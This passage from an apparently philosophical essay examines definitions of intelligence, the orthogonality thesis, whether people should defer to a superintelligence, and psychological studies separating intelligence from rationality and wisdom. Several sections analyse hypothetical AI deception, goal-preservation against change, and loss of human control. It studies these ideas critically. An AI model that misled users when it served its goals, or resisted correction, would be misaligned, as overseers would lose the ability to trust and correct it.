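In the same endnote Bostrom compares his definition with one by the computer scientist Shane Legg, for whom intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In 2007 Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, turned that sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which means any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
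- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward, which is a number.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so simple environments count for most.
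- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could produce and that keeps its total reward within the scale.
- Υ(π) is the sum, and the agent's intelligence.

Nobody can use this as a practical test, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program for each. That program's length also depends on the programming language. But the formula defines precisely what counts as intelligence, and a small example shows what it leaves out.

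Suppose there are only two environments. In environment A, the agent sorts hospital letters and earns a reward for each one it puts in the right tray. In environment B, it prescribes drugs and earns a reward each time it prescribes the one that numbs the fingers, whether or not the patient needs it. A's program is 2 bits long and B's is 3, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. These programs are unrealistically short, to keep the arithmetic simple.

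Two agents, the taker and the decliner, are equally good at sorting letters, and each can expect a reward of 0.8 in A. In B, the taker prescribes the drug to everyone and collects the full reward of 1, while the decliner prescribes it only to patients who need it and collects 0.2.

| Agent | Environment A | Environment B | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taker | 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.200 | 1/8 × 1.0 = 0.125 | 0.325 |
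| Decliner | 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.200 | 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.025 | 0.225 |

By this measure, the taker is more intelligent. Even if the decliner learned to sort letters perfectly, its total would rise only to 0.275. The calculation omits the harm to the patients' fingers because the formula counts harm only where an environment reduces the reward for it.

The full sum also includes environments that penalise needless prescriptions, where the decliner does well from the start and the taker loses reward. But an agent that learns what each environment rewards, and then does it, will soon do almost as well in those environments as the decliner, and it will beat the decliner in B. Agents that pursue whatever earns the reward therefore tend to score higher over all environments.

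The agent that declined may also have known exactly how to earn the full reward, but the formula gives it the same score as an agent that never worked this out. The score therefore doesn't distinguish unwillingness from inability. That is tolerable in a measure of capability, as long as nobody takes it for a measure of how good a mind is in general, since a machine could score lower because it had scruples.

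By 2014 Bostrom's idea of intelligence was close to Legg and Hutter's, and he had already based an argument on it. But nobody has shown that their work led him to drop wisdom.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) named this argument the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Bostrom puts intelligence on one axis and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, on the other. He claims that almost every point on the graph represents a possible mind, meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

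He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Searching for a good plan requires a goal, but the same kind of search works for very different goals. For example, a programmer can reverse a chess program's scoring so that it looks for the quickest way to lose. The program's skill at looking ahead works just as well for the new goal, and improving its search doesn't change how it scores positions.

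Bostrom therefore sees no paradox in a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to have as many paperclips as possible. Brundage describes an agent as intelligent as Einstein who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. That goal would be very strange in a human being, but it isn't a contradiction. Bostrom adds that a pointless goal is easier to program than a good one. It is simple to write a program that counts the digits of pi a computer has stored, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably measures human flourishing.

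The thesis includes the qualifier "more or less" because it has exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can alter itself and badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence whose goal was to count sand would be unlikely to decide that this was a waste of its time, because it would judge any change of goal by the goal it already had. If it came to care about music instead, it would count less sand, so it would have a reason to prevent the change. He lists some exceptions here too. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of others, for instance, or because it already wanted to become a different sort of agent.

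People often read more into the thesis than Bostrom put there. It is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. He says that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, and that successful designers could give a machine the goals they chose. Brundage goes further and says that in a designed system we control the motives and can "mix and match". That seems too confident about systems that learn much of their behaviour from examples.

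The thesis extends Aristotle's point about cleverness to minds of any strength. It also depends on Bostrom's removal of "general wisdom" from the definition. An intellect with far more general wisdom than any human being that still turned the world into paperclips would be hard to make sense of, but the idea is quite intelligible, though alarming, if the intellect is defined by its "cognitive performance" instead.

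### One word in two senses

In a 2022 article in the journal *Ratio*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the usual case for fearing superintelligence relies on an ambiguity. The first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that such an AI could have terrible goals.

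Müller and Cannon say that the premise about losing control needs general intelligence, the kind people have, which can be applied to any question, including whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, which finds ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it keeps one meaning, they argue, at least one premise is false. A general intelligence could think about its goals and reject the bad ones, and a merely instrumental one would not be superintelligent in the sense that the premise about losing control requires.

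They are right that people shift between meanings of "superintelligence". Someone who calls a machine better than us at everything, and then says it can't see that making paperclips is pointless, needs to explain why. But the case for danger doesn't depend on the word. A machine that was far better than people at engineering, hacking, persuasion and military planning could take control away from them, and these are all skills at finding means to an end. Bostrom anticipated a similar objection in 2014. He accepted that there may be a richer sense of "rational" in which a paperclip maximiser isn't fully rational, but said that it could still have enormous powers of instrumental reasoning.

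Such a machine could still think about goals. It could follow every argument against making paperclips, and predict which ones would persuade a philosopher, without changing its own goal. The violinist's hospital system might likewise predict exactly what she would regret and go on ranking treatments by survival. Müller and Cannon could answer that a system that only predicts moral arguments, and never treats them as reasons to act, lacks an ability that ordinary people have. That may be true, and it would be a reason not to call the machine superintelligent, but it would not help people who had lost control of it.

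Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. Their objection is strongest against anyone who defines "superintelligence" as a better mind in every respect and also accepts the orthogonality thesis.

### Could a great intellect discover morality?

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Some of them expect a superintelligence to discover what is right and wrong, as it would discover facts about physics, and to act accordingly. Kant is an obvious precursor of this view, since he thought that the moral law binds every rational being and that reason alone can move us to obey it.

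The argument works only if moral truths exist, the machine can discover them, and it wants to act on them once it has. A moral realist can accept the orthogonality thesis by denying either of the last two conditions.

Moral truths, if there are any, might be difficult for even a very powerful mind to discover. Lederberg thought that compassion and judgement require a lifetime of being human. If he was right, a machine could excel at mathematics and still not understand what is bad about humiliation. But many moral truths don't seem very hard to find. A machine that had read what people have written about cruelty would have plenty of material to learn from. It is reasonable to expect a superintelligence to know at least as much about ethics as a well-read person, provided it has some use for the knowledge.

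Motivation is the harder part. People often seem to know that they ought not to do something and do it anyway. David Hume explained this by saying that beliefs never move us to act without the help of a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could believe that making paperclips was wrong, have no desire to avoid doing wrong, and keep making them.

Some realists reject Hume's theory and say that anyone who really grasps that an act is wrong will have some motive not to do it. Bostrom says that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, the machine could have another, much stronger desire, as a smoker's craving can be stronger than his belief that he should stop. Or the machine might predict very accurately what people call wrong but never form the kind of moral beliefs that motivate, because its goal gives it no reason to.

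The realist can insist that the machine would then not have understood morality, and so would not be truly intelligent. Like the 1998 definition, this protects the claim by not counting any machine that behaves badly as intelligent. Without this move, the realist has to show that moral understanding would outweigh every other motive in every possible mind, and I know of no human in whom it always does.

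None of this refutes moral realism. If there are moral truths, people might still learn something by asking a superintelligence that knew more of them than we do, even if it was indifferent to them. But the thesis implies that we can't rely on its intelligence to make it care. If there are no moral truths, a greater intellect has nothing to discover about ends, and its intelligence gives it even less claim to be wiser about them.

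### Intelligence and power

In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed an objection to the idea of intelligence that Legg and Hutter had made precise. Asked what intelligence was, he had said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person had replied that the most intelligent person in the world must then be Donald Trump, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by that definition Stalin might be the most intelligent person in history.

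Patel could have chosen a definition closer to skill with abstract ideas. But intelligence in that sense doesn't necessarily bring power, since physicists do not run the world. He thinks that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and his intelligence alone would give him little power. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him.

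The objection only partly applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, which tests the same agent in every environment. A president's office is part of one environment rather than part of the president. If he had to start again in a town where nobody had heard of him, and in thousands of other situations, his average would show how much of his success came from his own abilities. The objection applies more strongly to the one-sentence version, which people use far more often and which doesn't mention starting again.

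Bostrom's definition avoids this problem more easily because it is based on cognitive performance. He says that to judge what a superintelligence could bring about, we must also consider the abilities of its competitors. By his account, then, a machine that could be overwhelmingly powerful without rivals could be much less powerful among many of them.

The objection is still useful against the quick inference that a superintelligence would control the world. A machine might design better engines than anyone alive while other people owned them, as happened to Trevithick. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world. That is not necessarily reassuring, because intelligence can be an important source of power without being the only one. Copies of a machine could cooperate more closely than people do,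 and they could acquire authority as presidents do, if enough people decided to give it to them.

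## Whether people should defer to a superintelligence, the debate since 2004

If people can give authority to machines, as they do to presidents, they need some idea of when that would be sensible. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) addressed the largest version of this problem, what the first superintelligence should do with the world. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought the superintelligence's programmers had no right to decide for everyone, since they were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anybody else.

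### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred must choose a box and guesses A, but the diamond is in B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his "volition" is box B, because he chose A only by being wrong about where the diamond was. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

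Yudkowsky then extended this to everyone, proposing that a superintelligence should begin by working out humankind's coherent extrapolated volition. This is what people would want if they knew more, had quicker minds, had become the kind of people they hope to be, and had spent longer maturing together. Their wishes count where they agree, but agreement isn't decided by majority vote, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

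He uses "distance" to mean how far such a prediction is from what a person wants now. Suppose the violinist refuses chemotherapy because she believes any dose will numb her fingers, when a lower dose would not. She would change her mind as soon as someone told her, so the distance is short. It would be medium if she would agree only after long education and argument, and long if, knowing more, she would want something she now finds incomprehensible.

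Between friends, Yudkowsky would stop at the short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering in others' lives to help them. He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions, since explaining why a wish was fatal and then granting it anyway would be little help.

So people would hand over the work of finding out what they would want, and a great deal of power to act on the result. They would not hand over the choice of ends to the machine's own tastes. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky insisted that the collective volition is not something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy. He also attached conditions:

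- If the predictions become too chaotic, the young AI does not guess. It calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.
- If people would not want such a system at all, it replaces itself with something they would want, or switches off.
- The programmers trust no part of the system until they see that it works better than they do.
- They may also need a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no.

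Yudkowsky was unsure whether a judge should be able to block the outcome. A judge from the America of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage, and might have blocked changes that most people now consider moral progress. But without a judge, nobody would look at the outcome before it became irreversible.

A deeper difficulty with the proposal is that Fred might become several different people, depending on what he studied and whom he met, and these wiser Freds might disagree. Yudkowsky knew this and wanted the machine to leave options open where the future was unpredictable. Still, nobody can check the prediction against the person Fred would have become, because that person never exists. Yudkowsky presented the proposal as unfinished and wrote that he might scrap it in 2005.

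### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

Bostrom used the proposal in his 2014 book as an example of what he called indirect normativity. Because we probably don't know the right values, people would specify a procedure for finding them instead of writing them down, and leave much of the thinking to the superintelligence. He based this on a principle of epistemic deference. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarizes it as the rule that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible.

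The principle is narrower than it may seem, because it concerns only the machine's opinions and gives it no right to command anybody. People are meant to defer to what the machine believes, but they would know only what it told them. Bostrom gives excellent reasons to think that a superintelligence might mislead us if that served its goals. Deference is therefore hardly feasible unless people have some way to get an honest answer from it.

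Whether the principle covers ethics depends on whether ethical opinions can be true or false. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) wrote that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. He added that its designers would decide its original motivations, so someone could accept all its conclusions about ethics and still not know what it intended to do.

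### Errors that nobody can predict

A machine's answer can be wrong even when we have no way to improve on it. Yudkowsky calls this efficiency, by analogy with a stock market whose errors nobody can predict from public information. *Superintelligent*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for which he wrote much of the AI material, gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but we can't conclude from the lightness of hydrogen atoms that its guess will probably be 10% too low, since it knows they are light too. The entry compares such a claim to predicting, without inside information, that Microsoft's shares will rise by 20% in six months.

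The machine's estimate may be much too high or much too low. If we had good reason to think it was too low, the machine would already have raised it for the same reason, assuming it had our information. But a skipper who has just seen smoke from his engine knows something about his chances that even the best forecaster may not.

Arbital applies the same idea to plans. If we expect a superintelligence to follow one plan, and then think of another that would serve its goal better, we should stop expecting the first, because the superintelligence will have found ours or a better one. "Better" here means better for the machine's own goal, whatever that is. If a superintelligence wanted to count sand, we couldn't improve on its methods, but that would give no one else a reason to want the sand counted.

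Efficiency, like Bostrom's old "general wisdom", is part of a definition. We can use the definition to decide how to treat a machine that meets it, but not to recognise one.

### Deferring to a forecast

Philosophers have a formula for full deference:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

P is your own probability, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". Suppose the skipper puts the chance of a gale at 50%, and the forecaster then puts it at 70%. If he defers to her fully, he moves to 70% rather than to the midpoint, 60%. Before he hears the forecast, his own figure must also equal the average of the forecasts he expects. If he thinks she is equally likely to announce 70% or 30%, he must start at 50%.

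This rule, known as Reflection, fails when a good expert is modest, meaning unsure of being the expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) sets out to fix this. Suppose the skipper wants to follow whichever of two forecasters has the better judgement, and one of them, Anna, thinks it 70% likely that she does. Reflection requires him to adopt Anna's opinions on the supposition that she is the better forecaster. He must then be 70% confident that she is better, but also 100% confident, because he is supposing it. The rule therefore contradicts itself, although people can surely learn from experts who doubt themselves.

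A popular fix is for the skipper to adopt the opinions Anna would hold if someone told her that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this requirement is too weak. Their counterexample is an expert who always assigns 80% probability to whichever of two possibilities is false. She could work out the truth if she were told that she is the expert, so she meets the requirement. But anyone who bet according to her actual opinions would lose every time.

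"Deference Done Better" proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision using her probabilities instead of your own. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney. It proves that this preference is equivalent to a condition called total trust, which requires that if you learn the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, your own estimate should be at least that number. The preference is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

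Total trust is possible even when an expert's probabilities are imperfect. Suppose the forecaster announces a 70% chance of a gale on half of days and 30% on the other half. She is too cautious, because gales follow 80% of her high forecasts and 20% of her low ones. The skipper earns £1,000 from a trip in good weather and loses £1,500 in a gale. A second skipper, whose boat is uninsured, also earns £1,000 in good weather but loses £5,000 in a gale. The table gives the average result each skipper would expect from sailing, depending on whose probability he used.

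| | His own 50% | Her 70% | Her 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First skipper | −£250, stay | −£750, stay | +£250, sail |
| Second skipper | −£2,000, stay | −£3,200, stay | −£800, stay |

The first skipper never sails and earns nothing if he relies on his own probability of 50%. If he uses the forecaster's probabilities instead, he sails on half of days and earns £500 per trip on average, because gales follow only 20% of her low forecasts. The second skipper stays in port whichever probabilities he uses. This is the right choice, since sailing after a low forecast would actually lose him £200 on average. Her caution may make a skipper miss some good days, but whatever he stands to gain or lose, he does at least as well on average with her probabilities as with his own 50%.

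An overconfident forecaster is more dangerous, even if she knows more than the skipper. Suppose she puts the chance of a gale at 90% half the time and 10% the other half, but gales follow 70% of her high forecasts and 30% of her low ones. A skipper who gains £1,000 by sailing in good weather and loses £4,000 by sailing into a gale would sail on her low forecasts, expecting to make £500, but would lose £500 on average. He would have done better to keep his own estimate of 50% and stay in port. Her forecasts contain useful information, but he would have to correct them before acting on them. A superintelligence could be far better informed than we are and still do the same damage if it were badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence did not match how often it was right.

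The two skippers use the same forecast but decide differently, because each combines it with his own gains and losses. Likewise, decisions in the proof always use the expert's probabilities and the client's utilities, meaning how much the client values each outcome. The theorem therefore gives nobody a reason to let a machine decide by its own utilities, however accurate the machine is.

People can also trust someone on some subjects but not others. Dorst and colleagues point out that we defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

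### Whether knowing better gives a right to command

Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher, gave an influential account of practical authority in his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view, an authority is normally legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Its directives then replace some of their own reasons instead of being weighed against them. For example, a skipper who accepts a harbour master's authority doesn't weigh an order closing the harbour against his own judgment of the weather.

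This seems to give a superintelligence authority almost automatically. If it knew better than the skipper when to sail, and better than the violinist what she would regret, both would apparently do better by obeying. But Raz also required that deciding correctly be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Choosing a drug dose probably meets that condition, while choosing a husband or what to do with one's last two years probably doesn't.

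Raz's test also applies separately to each person and subject. An experienced skipper might have no duty to follow the machine's directives in home waters but be foolish to ignore them in an unfamiliar sea. A machine could therefore pass the test on many subjects and still have no general right to rule.

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that even passing the test doesn't give anyone a right to command. If the skipper has a cousin who is brilliant with money, he may do much better by following all her instructions about his savings. Ignoring them would be silly, but it wouldn't wrong her. David Estlund, another American philosopher, called the move from "she knows best" to "she is in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. A follower of Raz can answer that the skipper may already owe his crew a safe passage, and that ignoring a superb forecaster would then wrong the crew. That is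 a good answer about the crew, but it still doesn't give the forecaster a right to command him.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a doctor who is very confident that her patient should take an anaesthetic to help him sleep. We still expect her to accept his refusal rather than slip the drug in with his other medicines. The paper proposes research on machines that would defer to people in the same way, but warns against too much deference. If a machine running a city's electricity grid shut off the power because one person told it to, many people could die. Superior knowledge doesn't settle either case. The patient's refusal mostly affects him, while the power cut would harm people who had no say.

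### Taking moral advice

If there are moral truths, a machine might still know what is right, and people could believe what it says without obeying it. Philosophers have long found this kind of belief strange. It seems normal for a man to believe that his train leaves at noon because a friend told him. But if he believes that eating meat is wrong only because his friend says so, and can give no reason of his own, most of us feel that something is missing. In 2009 the American philosopher Sarah McGrath called this the puzzle of pure moral deference. It is awkward for moral realists, because if morality consists of facts, people ought to be able to learn them from someone who knows them.

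McGrath's work also suggests a less mysterious reason for caution. The skipper can check a forecaster without knowing any meteorology, by waiting to see the weather, but he has no comparable way to check a moral adviser. He can compare her verdicts with his own moral judgements, though he went to her because he didn't trust those judgements.

Alison Hills, a British philosopher, argued in the same year that a man who takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong may well know that it is wrong, but doesn't understand why. He can't explain why or work out whether the same reasons apply to eating eggs. If he then gives up meat, he does the right thing without acting on the reasons that make it right. Aristotle similarly remarked that someone who only does what the laws prescribe is not yet just. Hills thinks the man should treat his friend's view as advice and think it through until he can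 see the reasons for himself.

The Israeli philosopher David Enoch countered that refusing to defer can be self-indulgent. He describes someone who tends to support each new war at first and regret it later, and who has a friend who gets these things right from the start. When the next war begins, people's lives depend on whether he judges it correctly, and wanting to work out the answer himself seems a poor reason to risk getting it wrong. Enoch's argument is strong when other people would suffer for the mistake and the adviser's record is clear. It is weaker for the violinist, who will bear most of the consequences herself. Also, the man in Enoch's example knows his friend's record because he later came to agree with the friend, so he used his own moral judgement to check it.

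The debate remains open. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) argues that all the main explanations of what is wrong with moral deference fail, whether they appeal to understanding, feeling, virtue or autonomy. She still defends a moderate suspicion of such deference on other grounds.

Unlike a wise but silent friend, a superintelligence could explain itself at any length and in any terms. If its explanation helped the violinist see the point, Hills would have little left to object to. But a machine that could explain anything could probably also make a bad argument sound good, and the violinist would feel much the same sense of understanding in either case.

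### Artificial epistemic authorities

Philosophers have recently asked whether AI systems already deserve some of this deference in factual matters. One older view is that they can't, because an epistemic authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues against requiring belief, since it seems obvious to him that some systems already serve as authorities. His account depends on whether a system is in a much better position than its user to know about some subject, whether it can help the user, and whether the user is right to think so. This seems the more useful test for a skipper relying on a forecast or a patient in a hospital, since neither is concerned with whether the system has an inner life.

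Lange then considers the view that the verdict of such a system should replace the user's own reasons, as a directive does for Raz. The case for it rests on track records. If the machine reliably beats you, mixing in your own opinion will on average make the answer worse. He finds three objections to this view, all of them familiar from debates about human experts, and thinks machines make each one worse:

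- No authority considers everything, but a machine's impressive record encourages users to assume that it has already taken account of what they know.
- People can get trapped with a bad authority. A machine that also selects what they read may trap them without their noticing, and it doesn't hesitate or contradict itself as a human fraud might.
- A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output has nothing to put in its place.

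The second objection seems too general, because many current systems express doubt and write out reasoning steps, though those steps may not reflect how they reached the answer.

Lange prefers to treat the system's output as one reason among others, though usually a very strong one. On this view, users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference if the question falls outside the system's tested domain, the system shows bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence the system probably didn't consider.

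The two views differ less than they appear to. Suppose the hospital system puts the violinist's risk of a dangerous reaction to the drug at 5%, and her doctor remembers that the violinist's brother reacted badly to it. If the system had the brother's record, the 5% already reflects it, and raising the figure would count the same fact twice. If the system didn't have the record, the doctor should raise the figure. With a machine that was efficient and had all our information, treating its output as one reason among others would lead to the same belief as letting it replace them all. In practice, the problem is finding out what information the machine has used, and under Lange's fourth condition the user has to do that. His first condition excludes the question of what the violinist should want, since nobody has tested the system on that.

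*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) sets a similar standard. It accepts that a technology can be a legitimate epistemic authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. It discusses a machine that predicts when it will finish a job. The user can treat the prediction as a kind of testimony, compare it with the actual finishing time and learn how far to trust it. A narrow tool can meet this standard more easily than a superintelligence, whose limits nobody could list in advance.

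### What thinking alone can't settle

Some writers doubt that deferring to a greater intelligence would bring the benefits people expect. In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, used the name "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence is all we need to solve hard problems. In his view, no mind, however powerful, could work out how to cure ageing by thinking about what people already know, because they don't yet know enough. Somebody has to run experiments, and these can't go faster than the processes they study in cells and bodies. The same is true in the violinist's case, because researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a new drug improves five-year survival.

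*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 paper, adds that problems such as climate change persist partly because many people and organisations act in their own short-term interest instead of cooperating. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and the paper points out that there may not be one. It also denies that intelligence is a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have abilities suited to their different lives, and a system could be superb in some respects but lack the abilities that a human problem requires.

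The paper's practical aim is to oppose the proposal to accept more climate damage now in order to build a superintelligence that will repair it. It argues that the damage is known while the benefit is speculative. Part of its case relies on the weaknesses of current AI systems and is likely to become outdated quickly, but its argument about cooperation does not depend on those weaknesses.

Others had already made the point about many kinds of intelligence. Ernest Davis, an American computer scientist, raised it against Bostrom's book. The post *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* disputes some of Davis's other arguments but accepts that Bostrom says too little about this point.

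The best answer to Kelly is that greater intelligence reduces the number of experiments needed. A good chemist doesn't test every substance on the shelf. A superintelligence could choose more informative trials, run many at once and find early signs in the blood that predict survival, so that later trials took only months. People would still need years to confirm that those signs predict survival, but they might have to do so only once. Arbital makes the general point that something limited can still be very large, as the temperature of a supernova is.

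Cleverness can also make cooperation easier by making it less expensive. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it helped that industry expected to find substitutes. If a machine invented clean energy that was much cheaper than coal, countries would need far less persuasion to stop burning coal. So the sceptics probably underestimate how many problems cleverness could solve. Their argument is stronger where people disagree about goals. An invention can't settle which of two countries should have a river that both need, though a clever enough one might make the river matter less.

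### Reliable machines and machines that people can check

Suppose two machines have given the same correct answers so far, but one is reliable and the other will start to mislead its users when lying serves its goals. The reliable machine deserves trust, but users have no better reason to trust it than to trust the other. Bostrom's principle depends on the superintelligence's beliefs being more likely to be true than ours. To act on the principle, people need to know both that this condition holds and that the machine is reporting what it believes.

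A good track record is some reason to trust a machine, but it doesn't rule out occasional errors. A machine that gets one answer in a hundred wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions in a row correctly, so even a perfect record of that length is compatible with a 1% error rate. That may be good enough for weather forecasts, where the record will keep growing. It is much less reassuring for a decision people can make only once, such as giving a machine control they could not take back.

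John Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway, compared Bostrom's reasoning about dangerous machines with sceptical theism. Sceptical theists say that God may have reasons for permitting evil that we can't understand, so we can't infer from an apparently pointless evil that no good God exists. Bostrom similarly argues that a machine may behave well only until it no longer needs to, so we can't infer from its good behaviour that it has good aims. Danaher thinks this kind of doubt threatens to undermine the ordinary evidence people use to judge anything about such a machine. He concludes that this problem either discredits Bostrom's warning or gives people another reason to take it seriously.

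The doubt applies less where people can check the answer itself instead of the machine. A mathematical proof is valid if every step holds, even if it comes from a liar, and an engineer can test a new alloy without knowing why the machine suggested it. Checking is harder when the evidence arrives late, and harder still when the only evidence is the user's own judgement, which the user meant to hand over. The violinist's doctor can check the recommended dose against trials. If the system predicts that the violinist will regret refusing treatment, she can find out only by refusing. If it tells her that survival should matter more to her than music, she can check that only against her own views about survival and music.

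## Evidence that capability and judgement can come apart, 2008–2026

Bostrom imagined an organisation that could invent almost anything but took no precautions against catastrophe. Psychologists have looked for a milder version of this combination in real people by testing whether those who score well on intelligence tests also avoid common reasoning mistakes.

### Biases that intelligence does not reduce

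*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) describes seven studies in which many biases showed no correlation with cognitive ability. People with high scores were about as likely as anyone else to keep paying for a failing project because they had already spent money on it, or to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate.

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side. Keith Stanovich and Richard West told one group that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% said the United States should ban it. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it really described, and were told that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51.4% supported it. Participants above the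 median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it.

Intelligence did help people avoid some other biases. In one kind of task, participants had to decide whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from two premises: all things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked. It does follow, though the first premise is false. Participants were asked to assume the premises were true and consider only the logic, and those with more cognitive ability found this easier.

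The instructions probably explain the difference. In the cigarette task, participants knew they had to put their own opinions aside, and intelligence helped them do it. In the car study, each person saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to consider how they would judge the same facts about a car from another country. Intelligent people may be good at correcting a bias, but they have to notice it first, and people rarely get a warning about bias outside courtrooms and examinations.

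*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 4% to 12%. One of the article's examples concerns a virus that affects one person in 1,000. A test detects it in everyone who has it, but also gives a positive result to 5% of people who don't. Asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the virus, people most often say 95%, and medical staff often get the question wrong too. The right answer is about 2%, or one in 51, because among 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 healthy people also test positive.

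Many of the participants in these studies were university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population, and this tends to make correlations smaller. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested 331 people with a wide range of ability in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. They also estimated the underlying abilities from what several tests had in common, which removes much of the random error in any single test. They found a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and general intelligence, so the two shared about 29% of their variation. This link is much stronger than Stanovich and West's figures suggest, but it is still weak enough that many intelligent people could reason badly. Burgoyne and colleagues used only four rationality tests and found a common ability behind some of them but not all.

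These studies don't measure whether people's goals are good. Stanovich and West define rationality as acting effectively to achieve one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence, so a person with harmful goals who never neglected a base rate would do well on their tests.

### Wise reasoning

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, measures something closer to wisdom. His participants read about a conflict, for instance in a letter to an advice column, and say how they think it will develop and why. Trained raters then look for six things in the answers:

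- considering the perspectives of the people involved;
- recognising that circumstances may change;
- allowing for more than one outcome;
- looking for a compromise;
- recognising the limits of one's own knowledge;
- looking for a way to resolve the conflict.

*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022) combined results from 16 articles and unpublished projects on wisdom and intelligence. When raters judged people's wisdom, it correlated with intelligence at only 0.15. The Berlin test was the only individual measure with a statistically significant correlation, at 0.22, so Grossmann's measure had no clear link with intelligence.

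The correlation between wisdom and intelligence also varied with the type of intelligence tested. Across all the wisdom measures, it was 0.21 for tests of vocabulary and acquired knowledge but 0.07 for tests of solving unfamiliar problems. People with large vocabularies may find it easier to sound wise to a rater. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text and may have the same advantage, so the higher correlation may be less promising for them than it seems.

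In *A route to well-being* (2012), Grossmann and colleagues found that Americans who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and lived longer. The link with well-being remained after the researchers controlled for verbal ability, personality and socioeconomic factors, while intelligence had no association with well-being. The correlation doesn't establish whether wise reasoning makes people happier, because happy people may find it easier to see an opponent's point of view.

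Wise reasoning also seems to depend on people's circumstances. A summary from the Jubilee Centre (2023) describes two studies in which people of higher social class reasoned less wisely about conflicts between individuals, even after the researchers controlled for IQ. The difference did not appear for conflicts in society at large. Perhaps people with less money depend more on getting along with those around them and so get more practice at it.

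### Reckoning and judgment

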